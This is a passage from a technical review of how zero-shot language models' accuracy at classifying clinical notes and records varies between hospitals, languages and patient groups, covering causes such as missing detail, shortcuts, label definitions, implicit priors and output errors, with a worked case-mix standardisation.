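Emory is the exception to the high averages. Its model, the older Llama 3 70B, averaged 65.7% and got only 41% right on one finding. The model's age probably isn't the only reason, because a Llama 3 model of unstated size reached 84.4% at UCSF. Diagnostic Imaging's *Clinical Applications of LLMs in Radiology* (2025), by a co-moderator of the conference session where the team presented the work, notes that Emory's reports were older and came from a larger group of radiologists. It adds that performance varied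 across centres even after the team standardised the set-up, and that low scores often reflect less uniform reports. Moassefi and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model gave a long explanation where the prompt asked for one word, even though the explanation was usually correct.

The models had more difficulty with pneumonia than with fractures or liver metastases. Klenske, reporting on the same presentation for the Radiological Society of North America, attributes this to ambiguous wording in the reports. A radiologist who sees a broken vertebra normally says so, but a shadow on a chest X-ray may be an infection, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung, and the report often leaves this open. The reader then has to decide whether "possible infection" counts as pneumonia. This supports the hypothesis somewhat within a single study, though it concerns how hard a finding is to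 classify and not directly how much accuracy varies between sites.

### Tasks with little variation

The COVID-19 symptom study is a better example of stable performance, since GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better in Indiana than in Boston with the same prompt. The Boston patients were 21 or younger, while the Indiana patients were of any age. Experts at each site labelled their own site's notes, so the score in Indiana could also have been lower if the two teams had applied the shared guidelines differently.

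The way McMurry and colleagues chose the notes may have helped. They first ran cTAKES, an older program that detects mentions of symptoms, and used its output to make sure that every symptom was represented. Notes that described a symptom in words cTAKES did not recognise were therefore less likely to enter the sample as positive examples, so the results apply mainly to notes that state symptoms in fairly standard language. They also tested only their best model in Indiana, so it is unknown whether Llama 2 70B, which had an F1 of 81.7% in Boston, would have held up as well elsewhere.

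GPT-4 was equally stable across sites at recognising whether a radiology report recommends a follow-up examination. In *Large Scale Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, its F1 was 0.973 on reports from the home institution and 0.969 on 2,000 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Radiologists usually state such recommendations explicitly, so the model has little to infer.

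In *Cross-Institutional Validation*, Cao, Lloyd and colleagues (2026) used a system called TRACER to find cardiac events in the records of 411 cancer patients at two institutions. The best accuracy was between 83.4% and 85.2% on the internal groups of patients, achieved by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.5% on the external group, achieved by Llama 3.3. Reporting only the best score at each site can hide variation, because a model that does badly at the second site is left out of the comparison. At each institution, at least one model worked well, but a hospital that had already settled on one of these models would need its score at both.

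Even a model trained at one hospital can transfer well when the task is to recognise diagnoses in the text. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text* describes a version of Mistral-24B trained on records from a sleep clinic in Bern. Its macro-F1 was 0.92 on Bern records and 0.88 on 250 American discharge summaries. Because the model was not zero-shot, some of the drop may be due to its training on Bern records.

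### Falls after surgery

Pillai, Blumke and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap in *Improving postsurgical fall detection for older Americans using LLM-driven analysis*, where they asked open models whether a clinical note recorded a fall after surgery. They judged Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B the best model with a zero-shot prompt.

| Mixtral-8x7B, zero-shot | Stanford Health Care | Veterans Health Administration |
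|---|---|---|
| Notes scored | 600 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 94% |
| Positive predictive value | 81% | 93% |
| Agreement between human readers (kappa) | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The model did worse at Stanford even though the researchers had developed the prompt there, so fitting the prompt to one site can't explain the gap. The gap may instead come from how they chose the notes. At Stanford, they took a random sample of notes, some in which a text search had found a fall and some with no mention of one. At the Veterans Health Administration, a national network of 172 medical centres, they looked for likely positive notes within 24 hours of an official fall report, and took likely negative ones from patients who had no such report. A nurse who writes a note a few hours after a fall will probably describe it plainly. The human readers also agreed more often on the veterans' notes, which suggests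 that those notes were easier to classify.

The task also involves more inference than it seems to. A note counts as positive only if it records a fall event, not an old fall, a risk of falling or a falling platelet count. Of 20 Stanford notes that all three tested models wrongly marked as falls, 17 described falls in the patient's past. Readers of such notes have to work out when the patient fell.

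That explains false alarms better than missed falls, and Mixtral missed a third of the falls in the Stanford sample. The notes contained enough information to find more of them, because Google's smaller Gemma-7B had a sensitivity of 87% on the same notes, though with a lower positive predictive value of 71%. Mixtral may have used a stricter definition of a fall, and the Stanford notes may have contained more borderline cases. The published results are not enough to distinguish this explanation from a real difference between the two health systems.

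### Suicidal ideation in two groups of patients

*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) used LLaMA-3.3-70B to mark each of 13 symptoms in patients' notes as present, explicitly denied or not mentioned. The model found every mention of suicidal thoughts as a current symptom (sensitivity 1.00) in the notes of patients with a vagus nerve stimulator, an implanted device that treats epilepsy and depression. It missed one in five (sensitivity 0.80) in the notes of patients who had undergone other major surgery.

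The notes presumably state whether a patient has reported such thoughts, so this gap seems to count against the hypothesis. The evidence is limited, though, because the 105 notes in the surgical test set came from only six patients. Notes about the same patient tend to repeat the same phrases, so one patient's records could account for the whole gap. The smallest model in the study also showed the opposite pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.30 on the stimulator notes and 0.50 on the surgical ones.

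Both groups came from the same academic medical centre, and the researchers had trained the model's final layer on labelled notes, mostly from COVID-19 patients, so the results don't compare zero-shot performance at two hospitals. The researchers also tested LLaMA-3.3-70B without this training, but published those results only for the stimulator notes. On those notes, its F1 for suicidal ideation, weighted by how common each answer was, was 0.80, compared with 0.94 after training.

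Thakkar and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume the system can detect psychiatric risk outside the population in which they validated it. Their caution is reasonable even though the size of the gap is very uncertain. The same model had an F1 of 0.91 or more for seizures in both groups, so an acceptable result for one symptom is weak evidence of an acceptable result for another.

### What patients want from an online consultation

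The clearest large drop in performance for a zero-shot model comes from China. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, models sorted patients' written enquiries into eight categories by what the patient wanted. The first set of enquiries came from one hospital's service in the WeChat app, and the second, with 497 enquiries, came from Haodf, a national consultation website.

| Weighted F1 | One hospital | National website | Change |
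|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 0.585 | 0.389 | −0.196 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (a medical model), zero-shot | 0.595 | 0.390 | −0.205 |
| Model trained on the hospital's enquiries | 0.680 | 0.582 | −0.098 |

Patients often describe a problem without saying what they want done about it, so the model has to infer their purpose. People on the national website are also more often contacting a doctor for the first time, while the hospital's patients are more often managing a chronic disease. This difference may account for some of the drop, because weighted F1 depends on case mix.

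The model trained on the hospital's own enquiries lost only half as much as the two zero-shot models when the site changed, so a lack of local training did not protect them. The study is too harsh in describing their scores on the national website as approaching random guessing, since picking one of eight categories at random would be right about 12.5% of the time.

### One hospital, three languages

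Records can differ in language even within a single hospital. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on orthopaedic notes from a hospital in Pakistan. Staff had written the notes in English, Hindi or Punjabi, so none were translations. The models assigned each note to one of six categories, such as spinal or hip problems. The test used equal numbers of notes per category in each language, so case mix can't explain any difference in performance between languages.

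| F1, zero-shot | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Different models did best in different languages. DeepSeek's model did better in Hindi than in English, although *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (2026), the team's earlier paper on the same kind of notes, had described language models as less reliable particularly in languages with little training data.

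These differences mean little, because none of the models could do the task. Their accuracy was between 19% and 31%, compared with 17% for random guessing among six categories. Zephyr's results for Hindi and Punjabi were identical to four decimal places, and they exactly match what a model would score by giving every note the same answer if there were five categories, although the study describes six. This suggests a problem with the model's output or the scoring rather than an effect of either language.

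The notes contained enough information to classify them well in all three languages, since a model that the researchers trained on labelled notes reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 in English, 0.84 in Hindi and 0.80 in Punjabi. All three zero-shot models date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards, so a model of late 2026 could well do far better in all three languages, but how evenly it would do so is unknown.

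### How well the hypothesis fits

The table shows these results alongside those for GPT-5 on causes of death. Deciding whether a text "states" the answer takes judgement, and anyone who decides after seeing the results can easily favour the hypothesis.

| Task | Model | Results by site or group | Does the text state the answer? | Does the case fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 symptoms | GPT-4 Turbo | F1 0.91 and 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
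| Follow-up recommendations | GPT-4 | F1 0.97 and 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Radiology findings | Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy 91%, 93% and 94% | Mostly | On average, but not for single findings |
| Cardiac events | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 | Accuracy 83–85% and 86% | Mostly | Unclear, because the models differ |
| Falls after surgery | Mixtral-8x7B | Sensitivity 67% and 94% | Partly | Unclear, because the samples differ |
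| Suicidal ideation | LLaMA-3.3-70B, trained | Sensitivity 100% and 80% | Mostly | No, but one group had six patients |
| Purpose of an enquiry | Qwen2.5-7B | F1 0.59 and 0.39 | No | Yes |
| Orthopaedic category | DeepSeek LLM 7B | F1 0.22, 0.33 and 0.13 | Often not | Unclear, because scores were near guessing |
| Cause of death | GPT-5 | 30% to 64% of deaths identified | Often not | Yes |

The hypothesis is a reasonably good rough guide, but only four cases clearly support it, and differences in model strength complicate even those. GPT-4 handled the two tasks with stable results, whereas a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) handled the enquiries. A stronger model might have inferred patients' wishes equally well on both services. GPT-5's results on causes of death show that a strong model's performance can still vary a great deal when it has to infer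 the answer, but they come from a single study.

The same study contains the best evidence against the hypothesis. Families can usually say outright that someone drowned or died in a fire, yet GPT-5 identified most of these adult deaths in Bohol and few in Uttar Pradesh. The radiology results also count against it, because accuracy on a single finding differed by up to 18 points between hospitals. An explicit answer in the text evidently makes stable performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

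Agreement between human readers may be a better guide to a model's performance than anyone's impression of whether the text is explicit. If two people who follow the same instructions often disagree about a note, the note doesn't contain a clear answer. Readers in the COVID-19 study had a mean kappa of 0.96, and GPT-4 Turbo's results were stable. In the falls study, both the readers' agreement and the model's sensitivity were higher for the veterans' notes. For the 13 symptoms in the study by Thakkar and colleagues, agreement was only 0.72. Three studies are too few to establish a rule, but a hospital can measure agreement on its own notes before it relies on a score measured elsewhere.

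### Which sites and which models

The hospitals in these studies are probably not typical. All six radiology centres were major academic institutions with staff who could run a language model locally and label 500 reports. A small hospital with scanned records and no research department would be unlikely to have joined. The Indiana emergency departments and the veterans' medical centres are a broader selection, but those studies pooled results across sites. If participating sites are more alike than hospitals in general, the published differences understate how much performance varies between hospitals. Emory's older reports, written by many different radiologists, may be more like an ordinary hospital's than the other centres' reports are.

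The models are also old. McMurry and colleagues' July 2025 paper used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from early 2024 because newer models, such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, were not available in their secure computing environment. Approval, labelling and publication cause similar delays elsewhere, and a comparison across several hospitals needs all of these at each one. More recent work often covers too few institutions to show how much performance varies between sites. *MedJev* (October 2026), a zero-shot study of medical prediction, used a single prompt for each task and cautions that its results may not hold at institutions with different patients, clinical practices or rates of the predicted outcomes.

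Newer models would probably avoid many of the errors described here, especially incorrectly formatted answers and the near-random results on orthopaedic notes. But even if they scored higher at every site, their scores could still differ between sites, as GPT-5's uneven results on verbal autopsies show.

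## How differences between sites turn into errors

Multi-site studies show that a model does better at one site than at another, but they rarely show why. Six causes are plausible: missing information, local language, shortcuts, differing label definitions, a fixed expectation of how common each category is, and faulty output. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied one thing at a time, such as a word in a note or the country named in a prompt. Several causes can operate at once, and nobody appears to have measured how much each contributes to a gap between two real sites.

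### Missing information

When a record lacks details, a model that must choose a category has to rely on general knowledge of what such patients usually have. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, gave Google's Gemini Ultra 52 short descriptions of patients. The model named the right disease 61.5% of the time when the description included symptoms, location, risk factors, age and sex, and 46.8% of the time when it included only symptoms. It did best on widespread or distinctive diseases, such as HIV and rabies, and worst on rarer ones and those with nonspecific symptoms, such as tuberculosis. So at sites with terse records, sensitivity will probably drop most for the categories that depend on the missing details.

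A model's accuracy can depend as much on who wrote a note as on which hospital it came from. In *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, whether patients with epilepsy had been free of seizures. All the notes came from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The model was right for 76% of notes by neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy, but for only 49% of notes by clinicians outside neurology. A second model, which the researchers had trained on notes by epilepsy specialists, scored 67% and 52% on the same two groups. Since two very different models both did badly on the non-neurologists' notes, those clinicians probably wrote less about seizures, or described them less clearly.

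A single score for the health system would hide this, but breaking down each site's results by the author's specialty or by the amount of relevant detail would reveal it. If two sites have similar accuracy on equally detailed records, missing information is a good explanation for the gap between their averages. A record's length is only a rough measure of how detailed it is, as the verbal autopsy narratives showed.

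General knowledge helps a model more with some tasks than with others. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, tested models on five prediction tasks with records from NYU Langone Health in New York. DeepSeek-R1, the best zero-shot model, had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting death in hospital. For readmission, length of stay, coding of other illnesses and refusal of insurance claims, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.71. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published case reports describe the signs of approaching death well, while web text contains little about hospital operations. Whether an insurer refuses a claim presumably also depends on local contracts and practices, which a model can't infer from medical knowledge.

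### Local language

Abbreviations vary between hospitals and even within one. Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, collected 100 obstetric notes in which doctors had headed the same kind of section "Assessment and Plan", "A/P", "A&P" or "A:P:". When models had to assign each line of these notes to a section, zero-shot Llama 3.3 70B achieved a weighted F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the best models trained on general hospital notes. Unfamiliar abbreviations are therefore not necessarily a serious problem for a large model, at least when the surrounding text makes their meaning clear.

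Evidence on whether translation lowers accuracy is mixed. When a researcher translated the 52 tropical disease descriptions into French, Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.0%. But *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, which tested GPT-4o on 4,917 cases in ten languages, found little difference between languages, and *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found no difference on exam questions in two languages. Newer models may be better at French. The text in the later studies was also unusually clean, because the rare disease cases were made by inserting standard medical terms into templates. Neither study provides much evidence about dialect, misspellings or notes that switch between languages mid-sentence.

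The language of a text can also change a model's answer even when the model understands the text. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a description of a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea in six languages, 30 times each. The model's average severity rating was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic, 20% in Chinese, 13% in Spanish and none in Hindi or Japanese. When the model first translated the Japanese text into English, the rate rose to 37%, so a failure to understand Japanese is unlikely to explain the difference.

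Wong's explanation is that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical habits. All 180 runs used the same imaginary patient, so we don't know how often this happens with other illnesses. If it is common, people who speak a minority language at a site would get different labels from others with the same symptoms, and only a breakdown by language within the site would show it.

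### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that often accompanies a category but is not evidence for it in the individual case. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used models to classify the social history in hospital notes as recording current drug use, past drug use or neither. They then calculated how often the models wrongly reported drug use for patients whose correct label was neither.

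| Llama 3.1 70B: share of non-users wrongly labelled as drug users | Note records drinking | Note records no drinking or nothing about it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 66% | 29% |
| Same prompt, mentions of alcohol removed from the notes | 55% | 25% |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 48% | 12% |
| Prompt with a warning not to infer one habit from another | 41% | 5% |
| Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% |

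The pattern for smoking was nearly the same, with false positive rates of 61% among smokers and 30% among others. Removing the mentions of alcohol, with nothing else in the notes changed, lowered the rate among drinkers by 11 points, so those mentions cause some of the errors. Most of the gap remained, and notes about drinkers may contain other misleading cues or be harder to read. Among drinkers, the model also wrongly labelled more men (71%) than women (54%) as drug users.

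Better prompts made errors rarer but did not spread them much more evenly between drinkers and others. The gap between the two groups was 37 points originally and 35 with the warning. Only step-by-step reasoning narrowed it noticeably, to 27 points.

Sakib and colleagues used notes from only one source, but their figures show how a gap between sites could arise. Suppose that 60% of the non-users at one hospital drink, and 10% at another. With the zero-shot error rates in the table, the model would wrongly label 51% of non-users as drug users at the first hospital and 33% at the second, although it treats drinkers the same way at both. A breakdown by site alone would show the difference in specificity but not the reason for it. Splitting each site's false positives by whether the note mentions alcohol would show that the model makes the same error at both sites and that only the share of drinkers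 differs.

A shortcut may raise accuracy at the site where developers test the model. If most drinkers there also used drugs, a model that inferred drug use from drinking would usually be right, and the error would become visible only at a site where few drinkers use drugs.

### Label definitions

Two sites can use the same category name for different things. In the epilepsy study, the reference labels counted patients as seizure-free if they had had no seizure since their last visit or within the past year, whichever period was shorter. But Ojemann and colleagues asked the model whether the patient had been seizure-free for 12 months. If someone had a seizure eight months ago and last saw the doctor three months ago, the reference label is "seizure-free", but the correct answer to the question is "no". Such cases would be common at a clinic that sees patients every three months and rare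 at one that sees them once a year. The model's score would therefore be lower at the first clinic, even if it read every note correctly.

Notes that don't mention drugs cause similar trouble, because one site may record "no drug use" and another "unknown". The labels in the shortcut study combined the two, so it made sense for the warning prompt to tell the model to choose "none" for these notes. At a site that keeps "unknown" separate, the same instruction would make the model mislabel every such note.

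Residual categories, such as "Unknown", are especially hard to guess. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), zero-shot models sorted reports of violent attacks by type. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95 on bombings, about the same as models trained on labelled reports. On "Unknown", its F1 was 0.07, and two other zero-shot models scored 0.03 and 0.09, while the trained models scored 0.61 and 0.65. The human coders evidently had a consistent way of deciding when an attack type was unknown, which models could learn from examples but not from the category's name.

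The most useful breakdown of errors is a misclassification matrix for each site. When sites define categories differently, many errors tend to fall between two neighbouring categories, often in one direction, while other categories are unaffected. A matrix can't show who is right, so readers from both sites need to label the same records. If they disagree with each other in the same way that the model disagrees with one of them, the errors come from the difference in definitions.

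### A fixed expectation of how common a category is

The same evidence can justify different answers at two sites. Imagine that every child death at both sites was due to either malaria or pneumonia, and that a family reports fever and fast breathing but nothing else. Suppose this combination occurs in 60% of malaria deaths and 30% of pneumonia deaths everywhere. Malaria causes 40% of the deaths at site A and 5% at site B. Bayes' rule gives the probability that such a death was due to malaria:

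probability of malaria = (0.6 × malaria share) / (0.6 × malaria share + 0.3 × pneumonia share)

At site A this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. At site B it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.285), or 10%. The best single answer is therefore malaria at site A and pneumonia at site B.

A model with no information about the site has to give the same answer at both sites. If its implicit prior is that malaria causes 20% of deaths, that answer is a probability of 33%.

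| Per 1,000 deaths | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with this evidence | 420 | 315 |
| Of these, due to malaria | 240 | 30 |
| Correct probability of malaria | 57% | 10% |
| Model's probability of malaria | 33% | 33% |
| Malaria deaths implied by the model's probabilities | 140 | 105 |

The model's estimate of malaria deaths is 100 too low at site A, where malaria is common, and 75 too high at site B, where it is rare. If software keeps only the likelier cause, it records pneumonia at both sites, which is wrong for 240 deaths at site A and 30 at site B. Comparing sensitivity for malaria across the sites would miss the problem, because the model treats malaria cases the same way at both and its sensitivity would be identical. Comparing each category's estimated share with its true share at each site would reveal it.

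When each category's expected share is known, the error is easy to correct by multiplying the category's probability by its true share at the site, dividing by its expected share, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For site A, this gives 0.333 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 0.667 for malaria and 0.667 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.5 for pneumonia. After rescaling, the probability of malaria is 57%.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, estimate the case mix built into a zero-shot model by averaging its predictions over a set of records. They call this average the implicit prior, and calculating it requires no labels. On financial sentiment, the implicit priors of the zero-shot models they tested differed from the true case mix by 17 to 38 percentage points, meaning that this share of the predictions would have to move to another category to match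 it. The difference was 23 to 27 points on hate speech and at most 3 points on requests to digital assistants, though in the digital assistant test the models chose among only 18 or 19 of the 150 categories at a time, always including the right one.

Other work suggests that models' expectations are unreliable. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often start with a biased estimate of how a coin will land, but update it in roughly the right way as they see more flips. In medicine, Nacher, Françoise and Adenis (2025) recall in *Large language models and their performance for the diagnosis of histoplasmosis* that ChatGPT 3.5 missed this fungal infection in 16 of 20 written cases. Histoplasmosis is a major and often undiagnosed illness among people with AIDS in South and Central America. A low expectation of the disease would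 explain the result, but so would ignorance of it, and the model is several generations old.

Differences in case mix probably matter less than the example suggests. Iqbal and colleagues simulated many changes in case mix without changing the texts within each category. They compared Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted category, with a classifier trained on each task. On a fixed set of 50 changes, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the trained classifier's on only one of five tasks, financial sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 points. Jev's initial miscalibration was the larger problem. On hate speech, its calibration error was 28 points before any change in case mix. This initial miscalibration also limits the correction above, which assumes that the model's probabilities were right for the case mix in its implicit prior.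 A correction based on Jev's implicit prior lowered the calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, and had no significant effect on the other three tasks.

### Output failures

A model may use a category that is not on the list it was given. In the study of note sections, Karacan and colleagues gave four models a list of permitted labels, and all four sometimes used others. Mistral 7B, for example, often labelled lines "substance-abuse" when the list had only "social-history". It used unlisted labels for 22% of the lines in general hospital notes and 18% in obstetric notes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 3.5% and 0.09%. The rate depended on the records and the category list as well as the model, so a low rate at one site does not guarantee a low rate at the next.

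The researchers then had GPT-4o replace each invented label with the closest permitted one. Karacan and colleagues report that macro-F1 rose by 9 to 33 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from how macro-F1 is averaged rather than from better labelling. Llama 3.3 70B had invented four labels, which it used on just five of the 5,352 obstetric lines. Correcting those five lines raised its macro-F1 from 0.58 to 0.67, while F1 weighted by the size of each category stayed at 0.86. Each invented label had apparently entered the average as an extra category with a score of zero. Averaging four zeros with 28 scores whose mean is 0.67 gives 0.59, close to the uncorrected 0.58.

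Five invalid answers can therefore lower a site's macro-F1 by nine points. Anyone comparing sites needs each site's rate of invalid answers before correction, and its macro-F1 calculated over only the permitted categories.

Constrained decoding prevents invented labels but can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns 10% probability to one permitted label, 2% to the other, and the rest to words not on the list. After the software discards those words and rescales, the first label appears to have a probability of 83%. *The Silent Vote* (2026) calls this renormalisation bias and identifies it as a significant source of overconfidence. The bias would be worst at sites whose records fit the category list badly, where a low-confidence warning would be most useful.

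Models can also default to catch-all categories. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four models label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They instructed the models to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure, and gave the same instructions to people who labelled 500 of the comments.

| Comments given each label, out of 500 | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
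|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok overused the catch-all labels "Other" and "Neutral" and detected few hateful or sarcastic comments. On average, the four models missed 80% of the hateful comments. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the overuse of catch-all labels to the instructions and describe it as universal, but Claude used those labels less often than people did. The human annotators also had the same instructions, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

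Models can agree with each other and still make this error. All four usually agreed that a comment was not sarcastic because they nearly always gave that answer, and their agreement on sarcasm was no better than chance. Comparing the share of records in the catch-all category under the model's labels and under the reference labels at each site can reveal the error. If people put many records into specific categories and the model does not, the model is probably labelling records from the site's rare categories as "Other".

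### Does telling the model about the site help?

Several of these problems look fixable with a few sentences in the prompt. A prompt can list local abbreviations, define what counts as a case, specify whether an unmentioned finding should be treated as absent, and add a locally common disease to the category list. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025) proposes that medical AI should also take account of a region's disease incidence, care practices and infrastructure.

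Site context can't supply details that nobody wrote down, and it is least available where it would be most useful. A health ministry that wants to know what share of deaths malaria causes can't put that figure in the prompt, and a figure borrowed from elsewhere may move the estimate in the wrong direction, as the recalibration did in Pemba.

GPT-5's performance also varied across the six verbal autopsy sites, even though Chen and colleagues gave the model the site's name and told it to consider what is common there. Performance might have varied more without this context.

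Controlled tests show that accurate context can help. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists. With no context, the model's three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt falsely described a primary care clinic. The benefit was mostly in the second and third suggestions. The first suggestion was right in 57.8% of cases without context and 60.2% with the accurate context, a difference that could be due to chance. A classifier that returns a single label might therefore gain very little.

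Asiedu and colleagues found a similar effect for location. Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell when they changed the location of patients with tropical diseases to San Francisco, and it fell least when the description also included full symptoms and risk factors. It is reasonable to treat a tropical disease as less likely in San Francisco, but the result also means that location has the most influence when a record contains little other information.

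Stating a percentage may not be enough. In the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the flips shown in the prompt had more influence than the coin's stated bias. If a prompt gives malaria's share as 5% but includes a worked example of a malaria death, the example could therefore outweigh the stated figure. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 neglects base rates about as often as people do. It also cites findings that language models neglect them less when the prompt gives frequencies, such as "5 of every 100 deaths", than when it gives percentages or probabilities.

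The most direct test of a place name's effect gives reason for caution. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) used records from a kidney disease survey in Bangladesh and changed only the country in the prompt. They selected 65 people with chronic kidney disease and 91 without it, all of whom both Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B had classified correctly with Bangladesh in the prompt.

| Country in the prompt | People with the disease whom Qwen3 8B identified |
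|---|---|
| Bangladesh, India, China, United States | 100% |
| Finland | 91% |
| France, Sri Lanka | 88% |
| Afghanistan | 78% |
| Norway, Iceland | 77% |

Qwen3 identified fewer cases when the prompt named Tonga, Mauritius or the Maldives, where the disease is relatively common, than when it named Finland, where prevalence is much lower. A model that adjusted sensibly for prevalence would have done the opposite. Mistral 7B was almost unaffected by the country named, except that it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 healthy people when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

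The design exaggerates the harm somewhat, because Munira and Kabir kept only people whom both models had classified correctly for Bangladesh, so changing the country could add errors but not correct any. Both models are also small. Still, naming the country in the prompt would have made Qwen3 miss almost a quarter of these patients in Norway for no medical reason.

Place names also affect larger and newer models. When Wong added a sentence saying that the patient was in the United States, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room much more often in every language except English. The rate rose from 0% to 47% in Japanese and from 20% to 97% in Chinese. Naming Tokyo in the English prompt lowered the rate from 30% to 7%. Some of this may be appropriate, because health systems differ in where such patients are supposed to go. But the inferred location does not seem to be the only reason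 for the differences between languages, because the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every prompt named the United States.

A place name in the prompt brings in everything the model associates with that place, including stereotypes about its residents. *One Patient, Many Contexts* warns of models giving similar patients different scores solely because of their region, age, sex or race. Not every attribute has this effect. Asiedu and colleagues found no significant change in Gemini Ultra's accuracy when they varied the patient's race. Where it does happen, the people most at risk are those unlike the typical patient at their site, such as a recent immigrant with a disease that is rare locally. An organisation could instead leave out the place name and state the facts it wants the model to use, such as the percentage of deaths caused by malaria. None of these experiments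 compared the two approaches.

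## Separating a different case mix from worse performance on the same cases

A model can score lower at one site than at another because the site has more of the cases that are hard everywhere, or because the model does worse there on cases it handles well elsewhere. The remedies differ. If a hospital scores lower because it treats more pneumonia, which the model often misses at every hospital, a special prompt for that hospital will achieve little. It may be better to have people read the doubtful chest cases at every hospital. But if the model misses road traffic deaths at one site and recognises them at others, someone needs to find out how that site's records or labels differ.

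*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction for models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital. A diagnosis may be more common in one group because the patients really differ, and retraining the model may then help. But if the difference comes only from how staff record the diagnosis, it may be better to change how they record it.

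### Splitting a gap into two parts

A model's accuracy at a site is a weighted average of its accuracy in each category:

accuracy at a site = sum over all categories of (category's share of records × accuracy in that category)

Two sites can therefore differ in overall accuracy because each category's share of cases differs, because accuracy within categories differs, or both. The example below takes GPT-5's accuracies for three causes of adult death from the verbal autopsy study by Chen and colleagues, but uses hypothetical case mixes.

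| | Stroke | Pneumonia | Road traffic | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohol: accuracy | 82% | 29% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Bohol: share of deaths | 50% | 20% | 30% | |
| Dar es Salaam: accuracy | 65% | 12% | 81% | 43.3% |
| Dar es Salaam: share of deaths | 20% | 50% | 30% | |

The gap is 31.7 percentage points. To find how much of it comes from case mix, we calculate what one site's overall accuracy would be if it had the other's case mix. Epidemiologists call this standardisation and use it to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

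| Overall accuracy | With Bohol's case mix | With Dar es Salaam's case mix |
|---|---|---|
| With Bohol's accuracies | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| With Dar es Salaam's accuracies | 59.2% | 43.3% |

With Bohol's case mix, GPT-5 would get 59.2% of the deaths in Dar es Salaam right. The difference between 75.0% and 59.2%, 15.8 points, is the within-category part of the gap, because the case mix is the same on both sides of the comparison. The remaining 15.9 points, from 59.2% to 43.3%, are the mix part, because only the shares change. In symbols, the calculation adds and subtracts the same middle figure:

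gap = sum of [Bohol's share × (Bohol's accuracy − Dar es Salaam's accuracy)] + sum of [(Bohol's share − Dar es Salaam's share) × Dar es Salaam's accuracy]

So even if Dar es Salaam had Bohol's case mix, about half of the gap would remain. Road traffic deaths contribute nothing to the part of the gap due to case mix, because their share is the same at both sites.

A difference in case mix can also hide a difference in accuracy on each cause. If the sites in the table swapped case mixes, GPT-5 would score 59.1% in Bohol and 59.2% in Dar es Salaam, although it would still be 13 to 17 points worse in Dar es Salaam on every cause. The calculation is therefore worth doing even when overall accuracy is equal.

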